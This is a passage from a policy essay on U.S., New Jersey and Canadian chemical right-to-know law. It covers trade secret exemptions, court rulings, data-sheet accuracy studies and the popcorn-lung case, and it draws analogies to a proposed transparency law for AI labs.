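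A company that withholds a chemical's identity faces a citation if its claim of secrecy fails. It also faces one if the secret is genuine but the requester has a legitimate health need, has signed the confidentiality agreement and can protect the information. Even a valid claim therefore gives the company only a promise of confidentiality from requesters who meet these conditions, and a fair chance that nobody will make the effort to request the information.

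OSHA may attach extra conditions to the disclosure if the company shows that a confidentiality agreement would not give enough protection. The company can also contest a citation before the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal, where a judge may examine the evidence in private. It can keep withholding the name while the case lasts. Paragraph (i) gives the company thirty days to refuse a request but sets no deadline for OSHA to decide or for the commission to rule, so a worker whose question is urgent but not a medical emergency could be breathing the chemical for a long time before getting an answer.

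### How chemical names became trade secrets

OSHA's short-lived proposal of January 1981 would have let companies keep formulas and processes secret but required them to disclose the identities of hazardous chemicals. The March 1982 proposal added an exemption for identities that were trade secrets. In *Auchter*, the Third Circuit called the exemption the most significant difference between the two proposals.

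According to the Federal Register notice, employers at the hearings disagreed with one another about secrecy. Unions wanted all identities disclosed so that they could investigate the hazards themselves, and employers who bought chemicals took much the same view of their own need to know. Chemical manufacturers, especially those that blend mixtures, argued for secrecy, saying that an ingredient's name could be essential to a business's survival.

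OSHA's 1982 proposal did not define "trade secret". The Chemical Manufacturers Association, Procter & Gamble and Michelin suggested the definition in the *Restatement*, and OSHA adopted it in the final rule but added, in brackets, "including chemical name or other unique chemical identifier". OSHA later said it had added the phrase only to make clear that identities were the one kind of trade secret a company might have to disclose. The unions and Public Citizen challenged the wording in court.

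### What the Third Circuit decided

The Third Circuit found that the added words went beyond clarification and gave chemical companies more protection than they had under the law of states that followed the *Restatement*. Ordinary trade secret law does not protect a product against reverse engineering, in which a competitor buys the product and analyses it to find out what it contains. But OSHA had explained in 1983 that an ingredient could remain a trade secret even if a competitor could in theory discover it that way, so long as no competitor was using the information.

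The court rejected OSHA's argument that it could balance trade secrets against safety, because the Occupational Safety and Health Act gave it no such power. The Act requires OSHA to set the standard that best protects workers' health "to the extent feasible", and its only provision on trade secrets concerns what the agency itself may reveal. The court ordered OSHA to write a new definition of trade secrets that excludes chemical identities others could readily discover by reverse engineering. Fewer ingredients should therefore qualify for protection as laboratory instruments get better and cheaper.

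In an aside, the judges suspected that OSHA had an unstated worry that the Constitution might protect trade secrets from regulators. They read earlier cases on nuclear licensing and pesticides as suggesting that the government could require companies to disclose even formulas and processes as a condition of selling hazardous products for use at work. Nobody had asked for that, so the remark did not decide the question. But it suggests that OSHA chose to exempt processes and was not legally required to.

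The court then considered whether the 1983 rule could limit non-emergency access to physicians, industrial hygienists, toxicologists and epidemiologists. OSHA had reasoned that using a chemical's name generally took professional training, that workers would be safe enough if professionals had access, and that wider access would lead to leaks. The Steelworkers pointed to workers without professional qualifications who had used chemical names to make their workplaces safer. The court found no substantial evidence that many non-union workers could get professional help before they needed treatment. Few local unions employed health professionals either.

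OSHA's most serious argument was that the more people know a secret, the harder it is to keep and the harder it is to trace a leak. It did not allege that workers were less trustworthy than doctors. The court agreed that the number of people mattered but thought this irrelevant to the unions' complaint, which was about the type of person with access. OSHA had no evidence that workers would break a confidentiality agreement more often than the same number of health professionals would.

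This answer is a little too simple, because admitting workers does increase the number of people who may ask. A better reply is that the court left in place the requirements that each requester show a health need and sign an agreement. The number of people who learn a given secret should therefore stay small, and the company will know who they are.

Judge James McGirr Kelly, a district judge sitting with the panel, dissented on this point alone. He saw no meaningful reason to give every employee a right to trade secrets, and thought health professionals were better placed to advise workers. He also thought Congress had made the Secretary of Labor something close to a trustee for the owners of trade secrets. The hearings gave some support for relying on professionals, since workers had generally said they wanted the names to give to someone such as their doctor. But Kelly described the ruling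 as giving access to anyone in the workplace who signs a confidentiality statement, and left out that each of them must also prove a need for the information.

The Third Circuit rejected the unions' other objections. They opposed the requirement that requests be in writing, but the court accepted that OSHA needed documents to settle disputes. They also warned that confidentiality agreements would deter health professionals from helping workers. The court called such agreements a well-accepted way to give access to a secret while protecting its owner, and noted the limits on damages clauses.

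### The 1985 and 1986 amendments

The decision came in May 1985, six months before chemical manufacturers had to start sending labels and data sheets. OSHA published an interim rule on 27 November, two days after that deadline, without first asking for public comment. The rule deleted the eight words, added the *Restatement* commentary as an appendix, and gave workers and their representatives access on the same terms as health professionals. The court had ordered access for employees and their "collective bargaining representatives", but OSHA wrote "designated representatives" to match the rest of the standard. As a result, workers without a union can also appoint someone to ask for them.

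OSHA insisted in the Federal Register notice that it had never meant to protect spurious claims and that the new definition did not change its interpretation. That is hard to reconcile with what it said in 1983 about reverse engineering.

OSHA also estimated how often people would use the right. For health professionals, it assumed that each of the roughly 6,000 members of the American Industrial Hygiene Association would make one or two requests a year. For workers, it assumed rates that varied by industry, up to eight requests a year per thousand production workers in chemicals, oil, and rubber and plastics. In total, it expected 17,000 to 33,000 requests a year, including 11,000 to 21,000 due to the court's ruling. It expected companies to spend about $300 on each request at first, mostly on lawyers, and less with practice. It estimated that the ruling would add $1.7 million to $2.5 million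 a year to the cost of the standard, an increase of at most 1.6%.

These figures were little more than guesses, since OSHA admitted that it could not tell how many trade secrets companies would claim and used its own judgement to set the rates per thousand workers. Its other evidence suggested a low number. Under the separate rule on exposure and medical records, complaints from workers who had not received what they asked for led to only about 20 citations a year.

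Nurses could still demand a chemical's identity only in an emergency, although a factory is more likely to have a nurse on site than a toxicologist. In December 1985 OSHA proposed adding occupational health nurses to the professionals who could make written requests. OSHA's 1986 final rule confirmed the new definition and workers' right of access from 30 September, and nurses' access began a month later. The list of professions was exhaustive until the 2024 revision turned it into a list of examples.

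## What did state laws add, and what did federal law displace?

Under the federal procedure, a worker who wants a secret chemical's name must explain in detail why they need it. New Jersey's *Worker and Community Right to Know Act* (1983), as printed by the New Jersey Department of Health and Senior Services, by contrast declares that people have an "inherent right to know the full range of the risks they face", at home as well as at work. The Act took effect in August 1984 and covers state and local government as well as a long list of industries, including manufacturing, hospitals, dry cleaners and car repair shops. Federal law has since displaced much of the Act for private companies, but the Act contains several provisions that the federal Hazard Communication Standard lacks.

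### Surveys filed with the state

Under the federal rule, the manufacturer decides whether a chemical is hazardous and writes the data sheet. New Jersey gave both jobs to the state. Its health department draws up a list of hazardous workplace substances and writes a fact sheet on each. The fact sheets must describe health effects in non-technical language and be available in Spanish. The environmental department keeps a second list of substances that threaten the wider public, all of which are also on the workplace list.

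Employers then have to report which of these substances they have. The Act requires them to send a workplace survey to the health department, the county, and the local fire and police departments. In a separate environmental survey, which covers fewer substances in more depth, employers report what they use each substance for, how much comes in, how much leaves in products, and how much escapes into the air and water. The state keeps both surveys for thirty years.

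A worker can ask the employer in writing for a survey or fact sheet, and the employer has five working days to supply it. The worker can also ask the state, as can any member of the public. The state has thirty days to reply and must keep an employee's request confidential, so the employer need not find out about it. Employers must tell job applicants, before hiring them, that the surveys and fact sheets exist.

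The environmental survey, unlike a safety data sheet, describes what one site does with a substance. It therefore looks like the better precedent for telling AI lab staff how models are used, though no source draws the comparison.

### Names on every container

The Act's labelling section also goes further than the federal rule. Employers must label each container of a hazardous substance with its chemical name and Chemical Abstracts Service registry number. Two years after the Act took effect, they had to start labelling nearly all other containers, whether or not the contents were hazardous. A mixture's label must name its five most plentiful ingredients, generally excluding any that make up less than 1% of the mixture.

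This is called universal labelling, and it avoids a weakness in the federal system, which requires a company to disclose an ingredient only if someone has found it hazardous. Under universal labelling, the Maryland foam workers could have read the name of the chemical in their catalyst on its label, even though nobody yet knew it was harmful, unless their employer had claimed the name as a trade secret. A similar rule for AI labs would require them to list every internal deployment, including those they consider harmless.

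The state later made exceptions. The health department's *Worker and Community Right to Know Act Rules* (2010) exempt containers of up to two kilograms or two litres from labelling unless they hold certain especially dangerous substances. An employer that doesn't know what is in a product must contact the supplier twice and keep a record of doing so. If more than 1% of the contents are still unknown, the label must read "Contents Unknown" or "Contents Partially Unknown".

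The Act exempts research laboratories from the surveys but not from training or labelling. Because a laboratory may have hundreds of small vials, it can label containers with a code if the code refers to a document that gives the chemical's name or its trade secret number. Employees must be able to look up the code at all times, close to where they work, and "without the permission or assistance of management". Under the rules, an employer must apply for this concession and provide a map of the research area, the share of working hours spent on research there, and written confirmation that the fire department is satisfied with the emergency arrangements.

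The condition about management is perhaps the most useful part of the Act for AI labs. A company could give an unreleased model a code name that means nothing to outsiders, while letting any employee look up what the model is and who is using it. If employees had to ask a manager first, many would not bother and some would be afraid to ask.

### A secrecy claim from filing to appeal

Under the New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Trade secret claim* (2013), a paint factory that wants to hide the name of the hardener in its primer sends the state two copies of its survey, one with the name concealed and one complete. The complete copy goes in an envelope marked "Confidential", which officials keep in a locked file or room. The copies for the county, the fire and police departments and the factory's own files also have the name concealed. On the drum, a trade secret registry number replaces the name.

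The state decides whether a trade secret claim is valid only when someone asks for the information or officials choose to look into the claim. Under the department's rules, anyone may ask without giving a health reason, and the department keeps the names of employees who ask confidential. The employer then has thirty days to justify its claim.

The employer must show that competitors do not know the substance. This test is stricter than the federal one, although officials weigh much the same six factors when applying it. The rules also accept a name that is part of a secret formula or process, which makes the test easier to meet.

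If the state rejects the claim, the employer can keep contesting the decision:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The health department decides on the request | 120 days, or 240 if many substances are involved |
| The employer asks for a hearing | 45 days |
| An administrative law judge hears the case, and the employer must prove the claim valid | None stated |
| The department accepts, changes or rejects the judge's recommendation | 45 days |
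| The employer notifies the department that it has appealed to the courts | 45 days |

These limits add up to 255 days in an ordinary case, not counting the hearing or the appeal, and the chemical's name stays hidden throughout. An employer that finally loses has ten days to put the name on its containers. This process is slow, but OSHA has no deadline for deciding a dispute.

Under New Jersey's procedure, the chemical's name becomes public if the trade secret claim fails, but if the claim succeeds, the requester gets nothing, however good their reason for asking. The only people who can obtain a valid secret are doctors who need the name for diagnosis or treatment, and state officials and contractors who need it for certain kinds of work. Under the federal rule, a union's industrial hygienist could get the same name by showing a health need and signing a confidentiality agreement. A law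 for AI labs should probably combine New Jersey's procedure, which is better at exposing weak claims, with the federal one, which is better at sharing genuine secrets with people who need them.

Officials who handle these secrets may not discuss them by telephone or email except in an emergency, and they must log each use of a document. Anyone who knowingly leaks a secret commits a crime.

By 2010 New Jersey had also allowed employers to claim a trade secret on a label without sending the secret to officials. An employer may invent its own registry number, keep the chemical's name on its premises, and send the department a notice with an emergency telephone number. An inspector may see where the employer keeps its secrets and how it files them, but not normally the secrets. This saves paperwork, reduces the risk of a leak from a government office, and brings the state closer to the federal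 system.

### Substances that nobody may keep secret

Employers can't claim secrecy for chemicals on the health department's special health hazard substance list. The list covers chemicals that cause cancer, genetic mutations or birth defects, and chemicals that are highly flammable, explosive, reactive or corrosive. In mixtures, the ban applies to chemicals that cause cancer, mutations or birth defects when they make up at least 0.1% of the mixture. For the other listed chemicals, the threshold is 1%, and the mixture must pose the same hazard as the chemical.

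Acetone meets the list's test for flammability, so a company whose flammable primer contains 1% acetone must name it, even if no competitor has thought of using it. But under the federal rule, a company can withhold the name of a chemical that causes cancer as long as it discloses the cancer risk.

The list has no category for damage to nerves or organs, so the foam catalyst's effect on the bladder would not have put it on the list, even after doctors discovered the effect.

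Businesses argued that the Act took their trade secrets without due process. The Third Circuit rejected this argument in *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1985), saying that earlier rulings on pesticides and nuclear licensing required it to uphold both the ban and the limited protection for other secrets. The Constitution therefore did not prevent New Jersey from deciding that some information was too important to keep from the people at risk.

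The definition of a trade secret also covers information whose secrecy a federal official has certified as necessary for national defence. Under the department's rules, an employer with this certificate does not have to show any commercial advantage. The clause sets no criteria for the official's decision and no expiry date for the certificate. Read literally, it would not help an employer hide a chemical on the special list, since the ban has no exception for defence, although the employer would surely argue that federal secrecy law overrides the ban. Copying this clause into a law for AI labs would be risky because military work is one of the uses that AI staff have protested about, and a certificate could keep it secret without anyone weighing their interest in knowing.

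### Refusing work, fines and lawsuits

The Act gives workers an unusual way to enforce a request. If an employer does not answer within five working days, the employee may refuse to work with the substance until it answers, without losing pay. The employee doesn't have to show, or even suspect, that the substance is dangerous. The department's rules make an exception if the employer is still waiting for a fact sheet it requested from the state.

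A worker's right to refuse work seems a better incentive than a fine, since a stopped production line costs money every hour. It might work less well at an AI lab, where one engineer's refusal to work on a model would rarely delay anything.

A worker can also complain to the state's labour commissioner. If the commissioner finds after a hearing that the employer ignored the request, the state must sue, and the penalty is at least $2,500 for each offence. For other violations, the health department can itself impose a fine, usually of up to $2,500. Its officials score each violation from 0 to 1 for seriousness and again for blame, then multiply the two scores by $2,500, so a violation that scored 0.6 and 0.5 would cost $750. An employer that ignores an order to stop may have to pay up to $1,000 a day more. The amounts in the statute have not risen with inflation and would be trivial for a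 large AI company.

Employers may not punish anyone for using a right under the Act. An employee who thinks this has happened has thirty days to complain. If the case reaches a hearing and there is evidence that the employee had used such a right beforehand, the employer must show just cause for its action by "clear and convincing evidence". This is a heavier burden than in most civil cases, where a party must show only that its account is more likely than not. However, the commissioner may decline to refer a complaint for a hearing even after finding it probably valid, which weakens the protection.

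Any person can sue an employer for breaking the Act, or sue the state departments for failing to enforce it, and the court can award legal costs. People can therefore seek enforcement themselves when officials lose interest or run short of staff.

An advisory council of eleven unpaid members helps revise the lists and reviews how the Act is working. The governor appoints them, mostly on the recommendation of particular groups. There is one seat each for the chemical industry, the oil industry, business associations, small businesses, unions, environmental groups, public interest groups, community organisations, firefighters, a doctor and an epidemiologist. The council can hold public hearings but can't issue orders.

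Private employers fund the scheme through an annual fee of up to $4 per employee, with a minimum of $75. A second fee, of $2 per employee, funds a separate pollution prevention programme. State and local governments pay neither fee.

### New York and California

New York's 1980 right-to-know law gives employers 72 hours, excluding weekends and holidays, to answer a worker's request. It also requires them to keep, for forty years, a record of which employees handled certain toxic substances. This record helps when a disease appears long after a worker has left, because it identifies the people exposed, which a New Jersey survey listing chemicals by site would not do.

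California's voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses to warn people, including workers and customers, before exposing them to chemicals the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. If prosecutors do not act within sixty days of a notice, private citizens can sue on the public's behalf and keep a quarter of any civil penalty. New Jersey's law offers a successful plaintiff legal costs but no share of the fine, so Californians have a much stronger motive to look for violations. They also have a motive to bring trivial cases, a common complaint about the law.

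### How the federal rule displaced state law

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, states may regulate any workplace safety issue on which OSHA has no standard. Once OSHA issues one, a state that wants its own rules must submit a plan for OSHA's approval. The plan must protect workers at least as well as the federal standard, and the state must pay to enforce it. California has an approved plan, which is why its workplace rules remain in force alongside the federal ones.

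In *Auchter*, several states joined the case to defend their disclosure laws against OSHA's 1983 rule. None had an approved plan. They argued that the rule was a "regulation", like the rule giving workers access to exposure records, rather than a "standard", and so would not automatically displace state law. The Third Circuit distinguished standards, which are meant to correct a particular significant risk, from regulations, which only help with enforcement and detection. OSHA had found that poor communication was itself a hazard, so the court held that the rule was a standard. Because of the same finding that justified giving workers information, the rule therefore overrode state laws that would have given them more, though at the time only in manufacturing.

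The judges doubted that Congress had cared much about sparing companies from differing state laws. They thought it wanted national rules so that states with strong protections would not be at a disadvantage to states with weak ones. But this did not change the result, because the Act's wording on standards was explicit.

### What the court left standing

Five months later, in October 1985, the same court decided *Hughey*. The state Chamber of Commerce, chemical and drug companies and a group of fragrance makers wanted the court to strike down New Jersey's whole Act. The trial judge had blocked the Act for the entire manufacturing sector. The Third Circuit went through it section by section, asking whether each part was mainly about workers' safety.

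The workplace survey failed this test in manufacturing. Any substance on the workplace list but not the environmental list was there because it threatened workers, and worker safety was OSHA's subject. Factory workers therefore lost the right to see the survey and to demand the state's fact sheets on workplace substances from their employers. The environmental survey survived because it informed the public and the emergency services. The state's lists, its trade secret procedure and the fees also survived. The court sent the labelling requirement back for a trial on whether two labelling systems would confuse workers.

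Pennsylvania businesses brought a similar case against a similar state statute, *Manufacturers Association of Tri-County v. Knepper*. They also accused the state of interfering with interstate commerce and taking property without compensation (opinion reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). The trial judge relied heavily on *Hughey* and rejected most of the challenges. The Third Circuit applied the same section-by-section method on appeal in 1986, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1987.

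Meanwhile, the federal rule expanded to all industries. The Third Circuit's *Associated Builders and Contractors, Inc. v. Brock* (1988) recounts that unions had to return to court after *Auchter* because OSHA wanted to begin a new round of public comment. In 1987 the court gave OSHA sixty days either to cover all workers or to explain each exclusion, and the agency issued the expanded rule that August. The White House budget office then tried to block three of its provisions as excessive paperwork, but the court overruled it.

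Extending the federal standard beyond manufacturing helped hospital and construction workers in states with no law of their own. But in New Jersey it displaced stronger state rules, which had survived outside manufacturing only because no federal standard had applied there.

The state did better in the trial on labels. According to Judge Edward Becker's opinion in *New Jersey Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1989), the businesses' experts predicted that workers would mix up the two systems, or see so many chemical names that they ignored the hazard warnings. The state's experts disagreed. The trial judge noted that containers already carried product numbers, disposal instructions and much else, and that an employer could draw a box around the New Jersey information or give it a heading. The Third Circuit accepted this and let universal labelling go ahead.

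The court reasoned that the labels were for firefighters, police officers and the community. A firefighter who needs to know that a drum contains water also needs to know if it contains something poisonous. But the judges conceded that it was reasonable to read the labels as meant for workers too. They said the 1985 decision bound them and that the businesses could take this argument to a higher court.

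### The Supreme Court's stricter test

The Supreme Court considered that kind of argument in *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), a case about Illinois laws that required hazardous waste workers to be trained and licensed. Illinois said the laws protected the public as well as the workers. The Court held, five to four, that federal law displaced them anyway. A state law that directly, substantially and specifically regulates workplace safety needs OSHA's approval, even if it also has another purpose. Laws that apply to everyone, such as traffic and fire codes, remain valid.

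The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughey*, where the court looked for the main purpose of each provision. A rule about labels on drums inside a factory directly affects workers, even if the legislature had firefighters in mind. New Jersey's labeling requirement might not survive a new challenge, but the state was still enforcing it in 2010, and the department's rules cited the 1989 decision as authority.

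Federal workplace safety law would be less likely to displace a state law for AI labs, because the state law would mainly aim to protect people outside the labs and OSHA has no standard on the subject. Other federal law could still displace it.

### Which parts of New Jersey's Act still apply

The Act's current text could easily mislead readers about whom it covers. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Employee requests for information; refusal to work; complaint; civil actions; penalty* (2023), the section on requests, still gives "any employee" the five-day answer and the right to refuse work, and does not mention preemption. Under the health department's rules, current to August 2010, private employers are exempt from the Act's workplace requirements but must follow its community provisions. Public employees keep nearly all of the Act's protections because the federal standard does not cover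 state and local government.

| Device | State and local government workers | Private-sector workers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Covers all listed substances | Covers environmental substances only |
| Fact sheets from the employer within five working days | Yes | No |
| Names on containers | Yes | Yes |
| Looking up laboratory codes without management | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Refusing work after an unanswered request | Yes | No |
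| Training | Under a state version of the federal standard | Under the federal standard |
| Confidential complaints to the health department | Yes | Yes, about the parts that still apply |

Protection against retaliation is less clear. The 1985 decision left the Act's ban on retaliation alone, but the health department's rules repeat the ban only for public employers. A private worker fired for using one of the remaining rights could rely on the statute but little else.

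A painter in a city government's garage can therefore demand a fact sheet on the primer and, if none arrives within five working days, stop using the primer without losing pay. A painter in a private body shop can't do this, but can still read the names of the main ingredients on any large container, unless a registry number has replaced a name, and ask the health department for its fact sheets. If the department fines an employer for breaking the rules, a city must post the order where employees will see it, while a private employer must send its copy to the fire department.

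## Have right-to-know laws informed and protected workers?

A right to training and data sheets protects workers only if employers obey the rule, the sheets are accurate, workers understand them, and someone changes what they do as a result. Researchers have studied compliance, accuracy and comprehension fairly often, with mostly discouraging results. They have rarely studied the effect on health, and the best evidence of any benefit concerns employers' behavior rather than workers'.

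### How many employers comply

Judging by citations, American employers break the Hazard Communication Standard more often than almost any other OSHA rule. Inspectors recorded 1,961 violations in fiscal year 2026, second only to fall protection, according to preliminary figures in Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Releases Top 10 Most-Cited Workplace Safety Standards* (2026). The final count for fiscal year 2025 was 3,010, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA reveals final 'Top 10' data for FY 2025*.

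The drop probably happened because OSHA inspected less or had not finished counting, rather than because employers improved. Citations fell for all ten of the most-cited standards, and those for fall protection fell even more steeply, from 6,992 to 4,041. Minnesota OSHA, which enforces the state's own workplace safety programme, cited the hazard communication and state right-to-know rules 475 times in fiscal 2025, more than twice as often as any other standard.

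Citations are a poor guide to how many employers comply because they depend on where inspectors go. A survey by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, is old but gives a better measure. For *OSHA Action Needed to Improve Compliance With Hazard Communication Standard* (1991), GAO sent questionnaires to a random sample of employers in construction, manufacturing and personal services such as dry cleaning and car repair, and received 1,120 replies, a response rate of 77%.

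Among employers that received data sheets, 52% reported failing at least one of three basic duties: keeping the sheets, training workers and labelling containers. The rate was 58% for employers with fewer than 20 workers and 20% for those with 500 or more. The true rates were probably higher, because employers were reporting their own conduct to GAO, a government auditor. GAO left out the roughly half of all employers that said they had received no data sheets, although many of them reported having chemicals that were probably hazardous.

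GAO also analysed more than 200,000 inspections from fiscal 1989 and 1990, in which inspectors had found violations of the standard at about a quarter of worksites. That is lower than the survey figure, even though OSHA concentrates on dangerous industries and on places with accidents or complaints. Inspectors are supposed to check hazard communication on every visit, but an inspector investigating a collapsed trench may not check the data sheets closely.

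Many small employers broke the rule because they didn't know about it. In the GAO survey, 29% of them had little or no awareness of the standard. Of those who had heard of it, 39% did not know that it applied to businesses with ten or fewer employees. *Small employers rack up the most HazCom violations* (2026), published by J. J. Keller, a company that sells compliance services, reports that employers with fewer than 20 staff still had the most violations in fiscal 2025. AI labs have legal departments and would know that a rule existed, so the 20% failure rate among large employers is probably the closer comparison.

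### What is wrong with the data sheets

Workers can get inadequate data sheets even when their employers do everything required of them. GAO described two OSHA-funded studies of the sheets. In 1988 the Harvard School of Public Health examined 196 sheets and found that most were incomplete or inadequate, especially on the effects of long-term exposure. About fifteen of the companies made products containing a chemical known to cause cancer in animals, and fewer than half of those companies disclosed this on the sheet. In January 1991 the consultants Kearney/Centaur reported that, of 134 sheets, 49 had correct information on health effects, 63 had adequate advice on protective equipment, and 11% were adequate in every area.

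A later review of the scientific literature, *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008), found much the same. It drew on 24 studies spanning more than 15 years, including laboratory analyses and workplace visits. Most of the evidence on accuracy showed that sheets left out chemicals that were in the product, among them known carcinogens and serious sensitisers, which can cause allergies such as asthma.

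OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004) accepted that inaccurate safety data sheets were in circulation but called the evidence anecdotal, because nobody had carried out a comprehensive study. OSHA also thought some researchers had judged the sheets more strictly than the law did. One study of toluene diisocyanate, an ingredient of polyurethane foam, had marked sheets as inaccurate for warning of "respiratory sensitization" without mentioning occupational asthma, although OSHA would have accepted either term.

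The studies find the same faults so consistently that "anecdotal" is hard to accept as a description of them together, though it is a fair criticism of a single study. OSHA is right that nobody can give a reliable national error rate, because each study covered a few hundred sheets at most and there were perhaps 650,000 hazardous products on the American market at the time.

OSHA explains the errors persuasively. The standard sets no qualifications for the people who write data sheets, and a small manufacturer may have no toxicologist. Companies rarely test their mixtures, so the writer often has to infer a product's effects from its ingredients. Fear of lawsuits makes the sheets longer and more complicated. Occupational Health & Safety reports that in 2026, out-of-date sheets are also concentrated among mixtures and small suppliers.

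Weak supervision must have contributed. GAO found that OSHA usually looked at data sheets in the workplaces that received them, long after the manufacturer had sent them out. Inspectors who noticed a bad sheet normally wrote to the manufacturer to ask for a correction, and OSHA seldom issued a citation. It kept no central file of these letters, so it could not tell which manufacturers repeatedly made mistakes.

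The standard sixteen-section format, which OSHA introduced in 2012, did not solve the problem. In its 2024 revision, OSHA cited several later studies that found omitted carcinogens, wrong classifications and missing advice on protective equipment. A 2019 study of mixtures found that the information on their hazards was almost entirely incorrect.

Safety data sheets for engineered nanomaterials, whose tiny particles can behave differently from the same substance in bulk, have been especially poor. *NanoSafe III*, a guide to handling these materials safely, cites a check of 67 sheets that rated 36% unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable. Suppliers often reuse the ordinary material's sheet without adding the hazards of the new form. An AI lab could easily make the same mistake by reusing an old model's safety document for its successor.

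### What Canadian officials found

Canada has better evidence, because officials there read the data sheets as part of their job. A Canadian supplier that wants to withhold a hazardous ingredient must file a claim with the government. From 1988 these claims went to an independent agency, the Hazardous Materials Information Review Commission. A screening officer at the commission decided whether the claim met the legal criteria and checked the accompanying data sheet against the disclosure rules. Health Canada, the federal health department, has since taken over the commission's work.

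The officers found problems nearly everywhere. The figures below, from the Hazardous Materials Information Review Commission's *MSDS Violations*, cover only some of the categories.

| Problem with the sheet | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of long-term exposure | 143 | 127 |
| Effects of short-term exposure | 90 | 119 |
| Hazardous ingredient not named | 51 | 50 |
| Wrongly advised giving water to someone who had swallowed the product | 97 | 80 |
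| Preparer's name, telephone number or date missing | 132 | 147 |
| Problem with registry number or filing date | 94 | 147 |
| All violations, including other categories | 2,028 | 2,103 |
| Claims reviewed | 225 | 245 |
| Average violations per claim | 9.0 | 8.6 |

The averages somewhat overstate how dangerous the sheets were, because about a fifth of the violations in 2004–05 concerned headings, wording, filing details or information about the preparer. But more than a quarter concerned how a product could harm the body, and another 15% concerned first aid, where bad advice can injure someone who would otherwise have recovered.

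The commission conceded that these sheets were not a random sample of the roughly 750,000 in use in Canada, though it thought the results were broadly indicative. Products with secret ingredients may be unusually complex, and so harder to describe. But these suppliers had more reason than most to be careful, because they knew an official would read their sheets, so sheets that nobody was going to check could well have been worse.

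Checking every sheet was slow, and until the late 1990s companies could wait up to five years to hear about their claims. The Hazardous Materials Information Review Commission's *Annual Report 2008-09* (2009) reports a backlog of 512 claims in March 2008. The commission added 17 staff, cut new reviewers' training from a year to two months, and completed 504 claims in the following year, which reduced the backlog to 257. Suppliers received a registry number when they filed, so they could sell a product with a faulty sheet while its claim awaited review.

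Companies rarely fought the results. The commission had once handled eight to ten appeals a year, but the appeal it handled in 2008 was the first in eight years. It attributed the decline to greater use of informal dispute resolution. Canada's experience suggests that companies can tolerate officials examining their secrets, which matters for any review of AI labs' secrecy claims.

In 2023 Health Canada began assessing companies' trade secret claims separately from their safety data sheets and labels, which gives companies a faster and more predictable answer, according to Spray Technology & Marketing's *What you need to know for Canadian compliance*. The Department of Justice Canada's *Hazardous Materials Information Review Act* still provides for officials to review the sheets. The change makes sense for companies, but they may now get approval to hide an ingredient before anyone has checked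 the warnings meant to make up for the omission.

### How often companies claim secrecy

Canada can count trade secret claims because suppliers must register them. Health Canada's *List of claims and exemptions under the Hazardous Materials Information Review Act* has 3,628 entries, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the old estimate of 750,000 sheets. The comparison is rough because the two figures are about twenty years apart and the list includes claims at different stages.

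Secrecy may not be as rare in the United States as in Canada. Canadian suppliers have to file paperwork and submit to a review, which probably deters some of them. American suppliers don't have to register anything (Taylor, 2020, *Canadian trade secret exemption basics for workplace hazardous products*). There appears to be no national count of how many American data sheets withhold an ingredient.

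No one appears to have published a count of how often workers, unions or doctors use the federal procedure to request a secret chemical identity, or how often companies refuse. No one seems to have checked OSHA's 1985 forecast against what happened, either. If requests are very rare, workers may have little use for chemical names, or the requirement to state their need in writing may be deterring them. A law for AI labs could avoid this uncertainty at little expense by requiring each lab to report how many requests it received and refused.

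### Whether workers understand the sheets

Many employers doubted that workers could understand the data sheets. In GAO's survey, 55% of employers who received sheets said most were too technical for their employees, and about 32% said most were too technical for managers too. The Printing Industries of America, a trade group, tested master printers with an average of three years of college and found that they understood at most about two thirds of the information. Kearney/Centaur tested four formats on workers for OSHA and found that many could not understand important information in any of them.

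OSHA answered in 2004 that data sheets are reference documents, written largely for safety professionals and doctors, and that workers have labels and training. This is reasonable in principle, but GAO's *Employers' Experiences in Complying With the Hazard Communication Standard* (1992), based on the same survey, found that almost 80% of the small employers who appeared to be complying had some difficulty with training. They often lacked the expertise to do it and found the sheets too complex to teach from. A bad sheet can therefore weaken training even if no worker reads it.

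In 1991 GAO recommended that OSHA prescribe the language and layout of safety data sheets, and OSHA did so in 2012. When it revised the rule in 2024, OSHA cited several studies in which the new format had improved comprehension. It also cited industry reports that training on the pictograms had helped workers distinguish the risk of immediate poisoning from the risk of long-term illness.

People who understand a warning during a test may not remember it at work. *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* found fewer than ten studies that had specifically investigated whether people remember chemical hazard information. The 2008 review of data sheets also found low awareness and use of the sheets in the workplaces studied.

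### The popcorn workers

In May 2000 a doctor told Missouri's health department about eight people with severe, irreversible lung disease who had all worked at the same microwave popcorn factory. Four were on waiting lists for lung transplants. Their illness resembled bronchiolitis obliterans, a rare disease in which scarring narrows and closes the smallest airways. Nobody knew of anything in the factory that could cause it.

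That November, NIOSH investigators examined 117 of the 135 people then working there. Kreiss and colleagues published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2002. Obstructed airways were 3.3 times as common among the workers as in the general population, and 10.8 times as common among those who had never smoked. Workers at the plant mixed butter flavouring into tanks of hot soybean oil. Diacetyl gives the flavouring much of its taste and smell, and the more of it a worker had breathed over time, the more likely they were to have damaged lungs.

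Diacetyl occurs naturally in butter, and American food regulators regarded it as safe to eat. That did not establish whether workers could safely breathe the vapour from a heated tank for eight hours a day, and the Hazard Communication Standard did not require anyone to find out.

There had been earlier warnings. In the mid-1980s NIOSH investigated a similar disease in two young workers at an Indiana company that made flavourings for bakeries. The investigators suspected that something in the mixing room was the cause but couldn't identify it. In 1993 the German chemical company BASF exposed rats to diacetyl vapour and found lung damage, but did not publish the study.

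Flavour companies guard their recipes closely, and a food factory may know an ingredient only as "butter flavouring", which must have made it harder to compare one plant with another. But the lack of toxicology data was probably a bigger obstacle. NIOSH can demand records that a worker can't, and it still failed to find the cause in Indiana. A data sheet that listed diacetyl without any lung hazard would have been of little use to a worker at the tank.

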